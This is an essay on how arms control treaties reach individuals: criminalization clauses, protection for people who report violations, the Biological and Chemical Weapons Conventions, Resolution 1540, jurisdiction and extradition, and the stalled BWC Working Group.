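# Treaty clauses that make prohibited weapons work an individual crime and protect those who report it

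## How a treaty can reach an individual

Arms control treaties are agreements between governments, and most of their provisions cover what governments may build, keep or use. But people make the weapons, and since the 1990s some of these treaties have expressly required each member state to pass laws punishing individuals who do what the treaty forbids. Such a provision is a criminalization clause. A reporter-protection clause would require states to shield people who report violations from punishment, dismissal or other harm. Writers on disarmament have proposed versions of it since the 1950s, but no arms treaty in force includes one. A recent draft agreement on artificial intelligence includes both clauses.

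Both clauses rest on some general law, which an invented case makes easier to follow. A chemist, a citizen of state B, takes a job in a laboratory in state A and makes a weapon there that a treaty bans. A colleague, a citizen of A, finds out. The colleague wants to tell the treaty's verification agency, an international body based abroad that checks whether states comply. Both states belong to the treaty. A's government may know nothing of the weapon, or it may have ordered the work. The same rules apply in either case, but they are much less useful to everyone if the government ordered the work.

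### Three routes to the chemist

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty binds "the parties to it", and an individual chemist is not a party. International law still puts duties on private people. Cogan (2011), in *The Regulatory Turn in International Law*, distinguishes duties that international law imposes directly from those that take effect only once a state acts, and argues that governments had been adopting both at an unprecedented rate over the previous two decades. A treaty can also reach a chemist through their employer.

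In arms control the usual route is indirect. A criminalization clause obliges A and B to pass penal legislation, meaning law that makes an act punishable, and the chemist then breaks A's statute or B's. Boister, a scholar of criminal law, uses the name transnational criminal law for offences that states create at home because a treaty obliges them to. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans those weapons, produces offences of this kind. The police, the judge and the prison all belong to a state, which can also choose to do nothing. According to the textbook chapter *Transnational Crimes of International Concern*, such offences carry no direct liability under international law. If neither A nor B has passed its statute, neither can charge her under the treaty itself.

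A much shorter list of acts is criminal under international law itself, whatever local law allows. *What Is an International Crime?* (Heller, 2017) reports that scholars nearly all agree the list consists of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, includes the use of poison gas among war crimes, but the chemist has only made the weapon. Aggression does not cover her either, since the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described it in *R v. Jones* (2006) as a crime of leaders that "minions and footsoldiers" cannot commit. She can be prosecuted this way only if somebody uses the weapon and a prosecutor can tie her to that use.

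Scholars disagree about how an act becomes an international crime. Most hold that international law criminalizes it directly. Heller thinks this conflicts with the usual view that international law comes from what states do and say, and argues that the law instead obliges every state to criminalize and prosecute such acts. If he is right, even the crime of genocide applies to individuals through states, and it differs from a treaty offence because no state can opt out. A government can, by contrast, decline to ratify a weapons treaty and leave the chemist's work lawful. Treaty offences can become international crimes over time. The textbook chapter gives the example of torture, which states now have a universal power to prosecute.

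A treaty can reach individuals through their employers by obliging a state or an international organization to write certain terms into the contracts, licences or grants under which people work. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this on a small scale for its own verification agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff must sign individual secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. A person who breaches a contract normally loses the job or money, and any harsher penalty requires a criminal statute. In the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), its Director-General considered the case of an inspector who leaks confidential data and found the legal basis for a prosecution incomplete, because most member states had not extended their penal law to what their citizens did abroad. Contract terms also depend on an employer who wants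 to enforce them. If the government ordered the weapon, the laboratory is unlikely to dismiss a chemist for making it.

Contracts can also carry rights, which matter more than duties to a colleague who reports violations. In the 1920s, railway officials from the Free City of Danzig who had passed into Polish service claimed money from the Polish railways under an agreement between the two governments. Poland replied that the agreement bound only the governments. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that states may use a treaty to adopt rules that individuals can enforce in national courts, if the states intend this, and that the Danzig courts could hear the claims. States could presumably write a right to report violations into weapons scientists' contracts in the same way.

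### Why the treaty needs a statute

Ratifying a treaty that bans a weapon does not make the weapon's maker a criminal, partly because countries bring treaties into domestic law in different ways. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that the usual division is between many civil law countries, where a treaty becomes domestic law on ratification, and common law countries, which must take a further step to give it domestic effect. Lawyers call the two systems monist and dualist. The United States falls between them. There, a treaty provision is self-executing if it becomes domestic law as soon as the country ratifies the treaty, and non-self-executing if courts can apply it only after Congress passes a law to carry it out.

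A treaty obligation can bind a country under international law without binding its courts, even when a person's life is at stake. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could ask for his consulate's help, though a treaty required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that no one disputed that the ruling bound the United States under international law. But it held that Texas could disregard the ruling because no statute had made the obligation domestic law. Quoting its own 1884 decision, the Court described a treaty as "primarily a compact between independent nations".

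American courts have more reason for caution when the government uses a treaty to imprison someone than when a person invokes one in his own defence, as Medellín did. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) cites federal appeals courts that say only Congress can create criminal liability, and that a treaty provision purporting to create it must therefore be non-self-executing. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on this point.

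British judges reached a similar result in *R v. Jones*. In early 2003 protesters entered British military sites, where some damaged fuel tankers and others chained themselves to tanks, to delay the invasion of Iraq. English law allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, and they said they were preventing the crime of aggression. Lord Bingham accepted that aggression was a crime under customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of the practice of states, but held that it was not a crime in England because Parliament had never made it one. "Statute is now the sole source of new criminal offences", he wrote, because elected representatives should decide what conduct deserves criminal punishment. If international agreement could create crimes in England, ministers and foreign governments could together change the criminal law without asking Parliament. He left open whether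 war crimes might be an exception. The Federal Court of Australia had already applied the same reasoning to genocide in *Nulyarimma v Thompson* (1999), holding that Australian courts could not then try it because no legislation provided for it.

A monist constitution would not help much to prosecute the chemist. According to the Peace and Justice Initiative's *Self-executing treaties*, a provision can work without a statute only if it is aimed at individuals and is precise enough to apply as it stands. A criminalization clause fails the first condition because it requires states to legislate. It also normally sets no sentence, and criminal courts in most countries follow the principle that a penalty must be set by law. The OPCW's Director-General accordingly described the Chemical Weapons Convention as not self-executing, with no exception for monist members.

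The state is still bound by the treaty, and under the Vienna Convention it may not invoke its internal law as a reason for failing to perform it. If A's parliament never passes the statute, the chemist can go on working, but A is in breach of its obligations to B and to every other party.

### Who could try the chemist

Suppose both states have passed their laws. A can prosecute under territorial jurisdiction, a state's power to punish what happens on its own soil, and the laboratory and the witnesses are there. If A ordered the weapon, A will not bring the case, and a prosecution depends on nationality jurisdiction, a state's power to punish its own citizens for acts committed abroad, which would let B try her. As the OPCW points out, every state accepts this principle but some use it only for a few specific crimes, so B's statute has to provide for it expressly. The chemical treaty requires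 B to do so for natural persons (human beings), so the duty would not cover a company from B that ran the laboratory in A.

Under universal jurisdiction, a state may punish an act no matter where it happened or who did it. State C, where the chemist spends her holidays, could arrest and try her without any other connection to the case. Sweden's criminal code gives its courts universal jurisdiction over crimes against the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such laws are common for the gravest crimes, and Heller cites a count of nearly 150 states that claim universal jurisdiction over at least one of the four crimes on his list.

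The power to try the chemist is of little use to B while she is still in A. B has to ask A to extradite her, and extradition commonly requires double criminality, meaning that the act must be punishable in both states. British judges applied this requirement to Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, whom London police arrested in 1998 after Spain accused him of torture. English courts had gained the power to try torture committed abroad only through a statute of 1988. According to the case digest *Domestic Offence requires Domestic Defence*, the House of Lords ruled in 1999 that extradition would fail for acts that were not yet an offence under English law when he allegedly committed them, but could proceed for later ones.

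A could likewise refuse B's extradition request if A had no statute of its own. A purely national law cannot remove this obstacle, known as double criminality, but a criminalization clause does once every party has enacted the same offence. The OPCW warns, however, that widely different penalties can still hold up cooperation. States have no general duty to extradite, and one that refuses is only expected to try the accused itself. If A's government is behind the weapon, it will do neither. The chemist is then safe while she stays in A, but at risk whenever she travels to a state that would try her or hand her over.

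### What the colleague needs

Plans for reporting violations tend not to distinguish four legally separate things. Permission means that A's law does not punish the colleague for telling the agency. A duty to report means that A's law punishes him if he stays silent. Protection from retaliation at home means that the law stops his employer and the authorities from dismissing, harassing or otherwise harming him for reporting. Asylum means that a foreign state lets him stay and protects him because he would be in danger if he went back.

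The law can give a person who knows of prohibited weapons work any of four things without the others: permission to report it, protection from retaliation, immunity from prosecution, or a duty to report. Permission alone keeps him out of prison, but he may still lose his job. A statute against retaliation may get him his job back but leave a prosecutor free to charge him with betraying secrets, unless it also rules out prosecution. A duty to report gives him an answer to anyone who calls him disloyal. But if the state that imposes the duty does not also protect him, he risks punishment for staying silent and retaliation or prosecution for reporting, and he may well keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out what he knew.

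The four also depend on different states. Permission, duty and protection at home must come from A, which has strong reason to withhold them if the weapon is its own. Asylum is the one thing that B or C can offer without A's consent, but the colleague has to get out of the country first, and it does nothing for relatives who stay behind. Whether refugee law covers an informant at all is a separate question. If A asks for him back, double criminality now helps him, because the state sheltering him must find an equivalent offence in its own law before extraditing him. The OPCW's list of standards for extradition also lets a state refuse when it has substantial grounds to think that the request is meant to punish political opinion. Treaties on legal assistance often exclude military offences and sometimes political ones. The OPCW thought such exceptions inappropriate for people who make chemical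 weapons, but a drafter who removes them for the chemist would need to keep them for the colleague.

Asylum matters so much because reporting a state weapons project is normally a crime. Guilt under secrecy laws generally depends on whether the person had authority to pass the information to its recipient, and usually not on whether the secret conceals something unlawful. In 2002 the House of Lords held that David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5 who had given material to a newspaper, could not argue that disclosure was in the public interest. The judges stressed that he could have taken his concerns to a number of officials at home. Such laws are not written to allow disclosure to a foreign agency, which a state may consider worse than a newspaper, since its inspectors come from other countries, including rivals, and a report on a weapon may well contain facts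 that an enemy could use. Governments are also unwilling to let each employee judge which secrets are lawful. In the extreme case of treason or sedition, Lord Bingham observed in *R v. Jones*, an unjust or unlawful cause on the government's part had never been a defence.

Unless A has written an exception into its secrecy law, a judge there will apply that law to the colleague as it stands. A has promised the other parties to the treaty not to have this weapon, and they have a good argument that it therefore has no legitimate secret to keep, because A cannot plead its secrecy laws as an excuse for a breach. In A's own courts, a colleague who makes this argument has the same problem as the protesters at the British bases, who also said that they were acting against their government's violation of international law. The courts need a statute to acquit the colleague on the basis of the treaty,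 just as they need one to convict the chemist.

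## The Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, opened for signature in 1972, two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and entered into force in 1975. Article IV bears on individuals, although it never mentions them. It requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of the agents and weapons that Article I bans. The duty applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

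A state can prohibit something by passing a law, but to prevent it, the state must also know what goes on in its laboratories, which takes licences, inspections and money. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who writes daily reports on the convention's meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), describes Article IV in *National implementation at WG6* (2025) as a positive duty on each state to enforce a negative duty on itself. He adds that the parties are states, not governments, so the duty survives a change of regime and covers private companies as well as ministries. Some firms have supplied illicit weapons networks without the authorities in their countries knowing.

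### What Article IV leaves out

Article IV does not mention legislation or punishment. Each party decides for itself which measures are necessary, and one that relied on an administrative order could argue that it had done enough. The article also does not clearly cover citizens abroad. If the chemist in the earlier example had been a biologist, her home state B could have said that a laboratory in state A was outside its territory and control. A citizen is arguably "under its jurisdiction" wherever she goes, but the parties have treated laws on conduct abroad as going beyond what the article requires. The article's list of activities omits use and transfer. Article III covers transfer, and a review conference declared in 1996 that the convention also bans use.

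The article does not mention people who report violations, and the convention has no verification agency to which they could report. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the treaty has 189 parties and no international organization to implement it. The unit has four staff members, who run meetings and collect the yearly reports that parties exchange to build confidence. Those reports are supposed to cover legislation. As of September 2025, the highest number of parties to submit one in a single year was 113.

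The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and have gradually read more into Article IV. A United Nations paper from the 2011 conference records the parties' call on one another to adopt legislative, administrative and judicial measures. The final declaration that year expressly included penal legislation, and asked states to apply their measures to their own citizens' acts anywhere, if their constitutions allowed it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, so a government would now find it awkward to argue that no criminal law was ever necessary. But "calls upon" expresses a request. A United Nations guide to national implementation has no formal status either, and its introduction says it is not intended to add obligations.

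Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, found considerable variation in how parties had implemented the Convention, and thought it far from clear that all had taken the necessary measures. Guthrie reports that some governments struggle to find parliamentary time for a law, while others pass one but lack the resources to enforce it.

### Two statutes

The United Kingdom passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it had ratified the convention. The Act forbids any person to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. As Pearson and Sims note, these are exactly the convention's prohibitions. They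 carry over the general purpose criterion, the rule that whether an agent is prohibited depends on the purpose it is held for, not only on what it is. For example, a person may lawfully hold anthrax bacteria for vaccine work but not for use in a weapon.

The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so Parliament has never needed to update a list of germs. A jury has to decide how much of an agent vaccine research can justify. Because the lack of a peaceful justification is part of the definition of the offence, the prosecution must in principle prove it. The Act does not specify a state of mind, although English courts normally presume that a serious crime requires one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Directors and managers can be guilty along with their company if they consented to the offence or their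 neglect made it possible. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government.

As first passed, the Act did not cover British citizens working abroad or make transfer an offence. In a 1998 white paper on export controls, which Pearson and Sims summarize, the government acknowledged that the biological law was narrower than the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 and said there was a strong case for matching the two. It also proposed to punish anyone in Britain, and any British person abroad, who helped a foreigner overseas to make such weapons. The ordinary law of aiding and abetting did not cover such help because the foreigner's own act was not a crime in English law. Parliament made these changes in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, more than 25 years after the original statute.

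The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but had no dedicated criminal statute until Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which became law in May 1990. The Act punishes whoever "knowingly" develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", and whoever knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so. The sentence can be a fine or imprisonment for any term of years or life. Under the Act's definition, holding an agent for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes does not count as holding it for use as a weapon. American courts can try an offence committed abroad if either the offender or the victim is a U.S. national.

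An American prosecutor had to prove both knowledge and a weapons purpose, whereas the British test is whether the agent's type and quantity had any peaceful justification. A defendant with a freezer full of plague bacteria and no evident plan was therefore harder to convict in the United States. Congress narrowed the difference in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 by adding a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Protective purposes remain lawful in both countries, so governments can run biological defence programs, and much of that work resembles the early stages of a weapons program.

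Neither statute protects a laboratory technician who reports prohibited weapons work. Any protection comes from general employment law, which is subject to secrecy laws in a government laboratory.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of its three depositary governments, which hold the treaty's official copies. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents as weapons. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged in 1992 that the program had continued in breach of the convention.

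Article IV required the Soviet Union to prohibit and prevent the work its own institutes were doing, so Moscow breached the convention both by running the program and by failing to stop it. The article could do little about the scientists, however. Even a word-for-word copy of the British Act would have changed nothing while the government that ordered the work also controlled the prosecutors. Russia later made it a crime to develop weapons of mass destruction that a treaty forbids, in a criminal code that took effect in 1997. Criminal laws do not normally apply to earlier acts, so the people who had staffed the Soviet program had little to fear from the new code.

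Foreign courts could not have stepped in either. Until 2001 Britain's statute applied only to conduct in the United Kingdom, and the American statute, from 1990, required an American offender or victim. Britain's limit was probably useful in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program to British intelligence. He had spent years on work that the convention banned but had broken no British law. If Britain had claimed universal jurisdiction over biological weapons offences, a prosecutor could have charged him, and a scientist in his position might have been less willing to come. Drafters who put a criminalization clause and a reporter-protection clause in the same treaty will have to decide how to treat an informant who is also an offender, because the people who know most about a secret program have usually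 worked on it.

The convention gave Pasechnik no way to report a breach himself. Under Article VI a party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Britain and the United States raised his account privately with the Soviet leadership.

### The Protocol and the American alternative

In 1994 a special conference of the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to strengthen the convention. The group spent the following years drafting a legally binding protocol that provided for declarations, visits to facilities and a dedicated organization. Article X of the draft, on national implementation, followed Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have required each state to prohibit natural and legal persons on its territory from doing what the convention forbids, to prohibit the same activities in any place under its control,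 and to prohibit its citizens from engaging in them anywhere.

In the July 1998 version, which Pearson and Sims reproduce, all three prohibitions are in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The phrase "enacting penal legislation" appears twice, separately bracketed each time. Even the agreed wording was weaker than the chemical treaty's in one respect, because a state "may, where requested" help others with investigations and prosecutions, whereas parties to the chemical treaty "shall" do so. The draft would also have had states declare the titles of certain laws, but Pearson and Sims observe that these laws controlled access to buildings where people handle pathogens and did not implement the convention. They wanted an article at least as strong as the chemical one. The draft article had no provision for people who report violations, and Pearson and Sims do not appear to have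 considered this a gap.

The negotiations ended in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. BWPP's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that several delegates wanted to go on without the United States, but that the group could act only by consensus. The group's mandate has never formally lapsed, and the parties have taken care to leave it untouched in later decisions.

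That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. On 1 November President George W. Bush proposed instead that every party enact strict national criminal laws against prohibited activities, with strong provisions for extradition. He also asked for national oversight of dangerous pathogens and a code of conduct for scientists. The American plan kept penal legislation, which had still been in brackets three years earlier, and dropped the declarations and visits that would have let outsiders check on a government.

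The plan had considerable merit against a lone poisoner or a terrorist cell. Such people break criminal laws that their own police want to enforce, and they would never have appeared in a state's declarations to an inspectorate. Matching laws would also have removed double criminality as an obstacle to extradition. But the plan would have been nearly useless against another Biopreparat, for the reasons that applied to the original. Its supporters could fairly answer that the Protocol's inspectors might also have missed a hidden program.

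The parties never wrote the American proposal into a treaty. When the review conference resumed in 2002 after a year's suspension, they agreed instead to hold annual meetings, with national measures, including penal legislation, as a topic for the first in 2003. The meetings could promote common understandings but not impose anything.

### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state, whether or not that state has joined any weapons treaty. Under the resolution, all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance.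 The resolution also requires states to account for and secure dangerous materials and to control their borders and exports.

The resolution imposes a firmer duty than Article IV because it requires laws, where the convention leaves the choice of measures open, and adds use and transfer to the prohibited acts. But its central paragraph does not expressly require criminal punishment. The resolution mentions "criminal or civil penalties" only in connection with export controls, though a law that threatened a would-be bioterrorist with only a civil fine would hardly be effective.

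The main limit of Resolution 1540 is its definition of a non-state actor, given in a footnote, as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers a terrorist cell or a company that sells fermenters on the side. It seems not to cover a scientist whom a defence ministry employs to make a weapon, in which case the resolution does not oblige any state to punish her. She may still be covered, because a state that has promised by treaty never to make biological weapons arguably has no lawful authority to confer on people who make them. That argument is respectable, but anyone making it would usually have to persuade the government that gave the orders, or a foreign court willing to pass judgment on that government. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is vague, but it makes no exception for people acting under state authority.

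International law had already taken a similar approach to terrorism. Pearson and Sims pointed to a UN convention on terrorist bombings, adopted in December 1997, that focuses on individuals instead of states. Under it, "any person" who unlawfully and intentionally sets off a lethal device in a public place commits an offence. Such devices include those that release biological agents or toxins. Parties must make these acts punishable by penalties that reflect their gravity. But the convention applies only once a person has carried out, attempted or contributed to an attack, whereas Resolution 1540 covers the earlier stages of making and acquiring a weapon.

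A Security Council committee monitors how states implement the resolution, and the Council has extended its mandate to 2032. By the middle of 2016, 176 of the UN's 193 members had sent it at least a first report, though submitting a report does not show that a state has implemented the resolution. The committee also keeps a table of each state's relevant laws, but it insists that these tables do not measure compliance, and a listed law may never have been enforced. Still, Resolution 1540 has given governments a reason to legislate that the convention alone had not. For some states, according to Guthrie, keeping weapons materials away from terrorists is the main reason to help others implement the convention. Where a ministry has drafted one law to implement both the convention and the resolution, its scope depends on whether the drafters took their definition from the convention or from the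 resolution's footnote.

The resolution does not protect informants. It asks states to inform industry and the public about their obligations under the new laws, but it does not provide for communication from laboratories to governments.

### The Working Group

The parties did not seriously return to legally binding measures until the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, which set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group works by consensus, and its mandate covers seven topics, including verification and national implementation. It was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and by the end of 2026 at the latest.

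National implementation was a small part of its work. When delegates debated it in August 2025, several emphasized that legislation achieves little without enforcement, and the Philippines suggested that "budget allocation is the highest form of policy implementation". BWPP's *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025) records a split over whether the text should mention codes of conduct for scientists at all. Some delegations also repeated an old complaint that export controls, which count as implementation, are too restrictive. According to Guthrie, the results were modest because implementation is by definition each state's own responsibility, and the parties together can do little beyond encouraging and helping.

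The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, supports his view. It would encourage states to strengthen, review and update their laws on materials and technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses, develop voluntary codes of conduct, appoint national contact points and raise awareness. The recommendations include no duty to pass penal laws and do not mention citizens abroad. On both points the draft is weaker than the 2011 review conference declaration. It does not replace that declaration, but a government looking for the parties' latest view would find less in it. BWPP's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegates agreed on the paragraph about awareness-raising and education.

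The October recommendations also contain nothing on people who report violations, though two of them come close. One encourages states to promote a "culture of responsibility" among professionals through voluntary codes and education in bioethics. Such a code could instruct scientists to report violations, but it could not protect them from being dismissed or prosecuted for doing so. The other proposes a further group on compliance and verification, which would consider, among other things, how to investigate allegations of non-compliance quickly and credibly while protecting sensitive national security information. The draft does not say who might make these allegations or what would happen to them. If the parties ever add a rule on informants, it would most likely come through this group, but under the draft the group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032.

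Whether even this much survives depends on the Working Group's tenth and last session, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. The document list in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* shows that the chair's draft had reached its seventh revision of the year's second round by late August. By then delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to BWPP's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no agreed paragraph binds anyone until the parties have agreed on the whole text. The remaining disputes include trade sanctions, the place of consensus in future bodies and the powers of the annual meetings.

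BWPP's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. In August the United States also raised difficulties over legally binding verification and outside donors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Moving to the Protocol would shift attention further from the people who make such weapons.

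Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that the session opened on 7 December with a video address from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who argued that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons. If delegates adopt the report, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which will decide whether to act on it. Article IV would not change, and each state would still choose which measures are necessary.

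## The Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Article VII, in the text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures" in accordance with its constitutional processes, as Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention does. But Article VII leaves governments much less room because it also lists three things that those measures must achieve, two of which call for penal legislation. A government must create the offence, but it can do so in a special act, its criminal code or a decree. The OPCW's compendium of national laws has examples of each.

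### Whom the article covers, and where

Subparagraph (a) requires a state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" from doing anything that the convention forbids states to do. The duty applies to people of any nationality on the state's territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction "as recognized by international law", such as a ship flying its flag. If the chemist from state B makes nerve gas in state A, A needs a law under which she is guilty, and that law must also cover the company that runs the laboratory.

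The prohibition must include "enacting penal legislation", a phrase that Article IV of the biological treaty lacks. In his 1998 note on Article VII, the OPCW's Director-General took "penal" to cover administrative as well as criminal sanctions, and some parties had attached administrative sanctions to minor offences. This reading also helps states whose law does not recognize crimes by companies. But a state that punished weapon-making only with an administrative fine would give other states little basis for extraditing anyone.

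Subparagraph (a) makes no exception for people in state service, whereas Security Council Resolution 1540 covers only those who act without a state's lawful authority. A national statute can still leave officials out by accident, because in some legal systems general words in an act do not bind the government. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts how this issue came up in Britain in 1995, when the government consulted the public on its bill. After a vigorous debate, Parliament added what became section 37 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies the Act to "persons in the public service of the Crown" as it does to everyone else. Australia and Canada had already passed similar clauses, which British campaigners cited as proof that it could be done. Sims wanted every party to bind its officials, defence scientists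 and soldiers, and the politicians who instruct them.

A clause like section 37 removes an excuse, but a government can still control its own prosecutors. The clause may matter more after that government has fallen, because a later one can prosecute if the law was already in force when the work was done. Russia had no such law during the Soviet biological program.

Article I lists the forbidden acts. A state may never develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons, use them, or engage in military preparations to use them. It also may not assist, encourage or induce "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention prohibits, so a statute that follows the treaty makes helping a separate offence, even if the person helped breaks no law. Britain's biological weapons statute had no such rule until 2001.

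Subparagraph (b) requires a state not to permit any prohibited activity "in any place under its control". It mentions neither persons nor legislation, and it covers places that a state controls without having ordinary jurisdiction there, such as territory its army occupies. Sims reads it as requiring action, as strictly as the duty to "prevent" in the biological treaty does. The Director-General similarly concluded in 1998 that states should enforce their laws and prosecute alleged offenders. On this reading, a government with an excellent statute is still in breach if it never investigates anyone.

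Subparagraph (c) requires each state to extend its penal legislation to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". "Anywhere" includes countries that never joined the treaty, so B must be able to punish the chemist even if her work was lawful where she did it. Her extradition may be blocked in that case by double criminality, the rule that the act must be a crime in both countries. The duty does not cover companies, or a foreigner who makes a weapon abroad, even one who has lived in B for decades.

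### Why guilt depends on purpose

All the acts in Article I involve chemical weapons, which Article II defines largely by the intended use of a chemical. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under the general purpose criterion, such a chemical, or a precursor from which it can be made, is a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the convention allows and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The allowed purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

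A waterworks, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a single cylinder bought for release in a crowded station is a chemical weapon from the moment of purchase. The definition is broad enough to cover a private poisoning, a result the U.S. Supreme Court avoided in *Bond v. United States* by reading the American statute narrowly.

A scientist's guilt can depend on her intention when nothing visible in her laboratory would settle the matter. If two chemists synthesize the same few grams of nerve agent by the same method, one to test gas masks and the other to supply an assassin, only the second has made a weapon. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose, so a chemist who sincerely wanted to study nerve agents could still be guilty if she filled a warehouse with them.

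The criterion applies differently to hardware. Munitions and devices count as chemical weapons if they are specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. An engineer who designs a shell to spread nerve agent will find it harder to claim an innocent purpose than the chemist who made the agent.

Article II does not specify whose intention counts, which matters because a weapons program divides its work among hundreds of people. A technician may make one precursor without knowing what it is for, so the statute has to specify how much she must have known to be guilty. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample clauses for drafters, leaves a blank for the level of intent in every offence and suggests "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence". If a parliament chooses "knowingly", the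 prosecution must show that the technician knew about the weapon. If it chooses "recklessly", it may be enough to show that she saw the risk and carried on. Secret programs usually tell their staff as little as possible, so a law that requires knowledge will lead to far fewer convictions among them.

Sims stresses that the convention's ban was never confined to the chemicals on its three lists, known as the Schedules. The lists exist mainly to decide which chemicals states must declare and which plants inspectors visit. National law has to copy the general purpose criterion to be as wide as the treaty. Otherwise a person who invents a new poison commits no crime until a government adds it to a list, which can take years. In 2019 the parties agreed to add several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, the strictest list, including the Novichok nerve agents, whose existence the Russian chemist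 Vil Mirzayanov had helped to make public in the 1990s. The changes took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 parties had brought them into national law or had needed no amendment to do so, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

According to the same report, 139 parties had fully defined "purposes not prohibited" in their legislation, up from 96 in 2013. Some of the others instead have a general clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. Where a state has neither, a court may have no legal test for distinguishing a weapon from a reagent.

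The Kit's clauses also set stricter rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. A person may produce them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in a licensed facility, although a state may exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for purposes other than protection. A chemist who made a larger amount for legitimate research without a licence would be guilty of illegal production, but not of making a weapon.

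### From the treaty to a statute

In 1996, a year before the convention entered into force, the body preparing for the new organization circulated a model law for governments to draw on. Its central article began "No person shall" and repeated the prohibitions of Article I almost word for word. The drafters added the verbs "own" and "possess", which Article I lacks, so that the law would work against terrorists. They also included the controls on trade in scheduled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and a sentence extending the article to citizens abroad. The covering note advised penalties "severe enough to deter possible violators" and mentioned that some countries' drafts already provided for life imprisonment.

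By 1998 some parties had gone further and punished less obvious ways of defeating the treaty. The Director-General's examples include making false declarations, moving declared weapons anywhere except to be destroyed, refusing inspectors access to a site, damaging their seals and breaching confidentiality.

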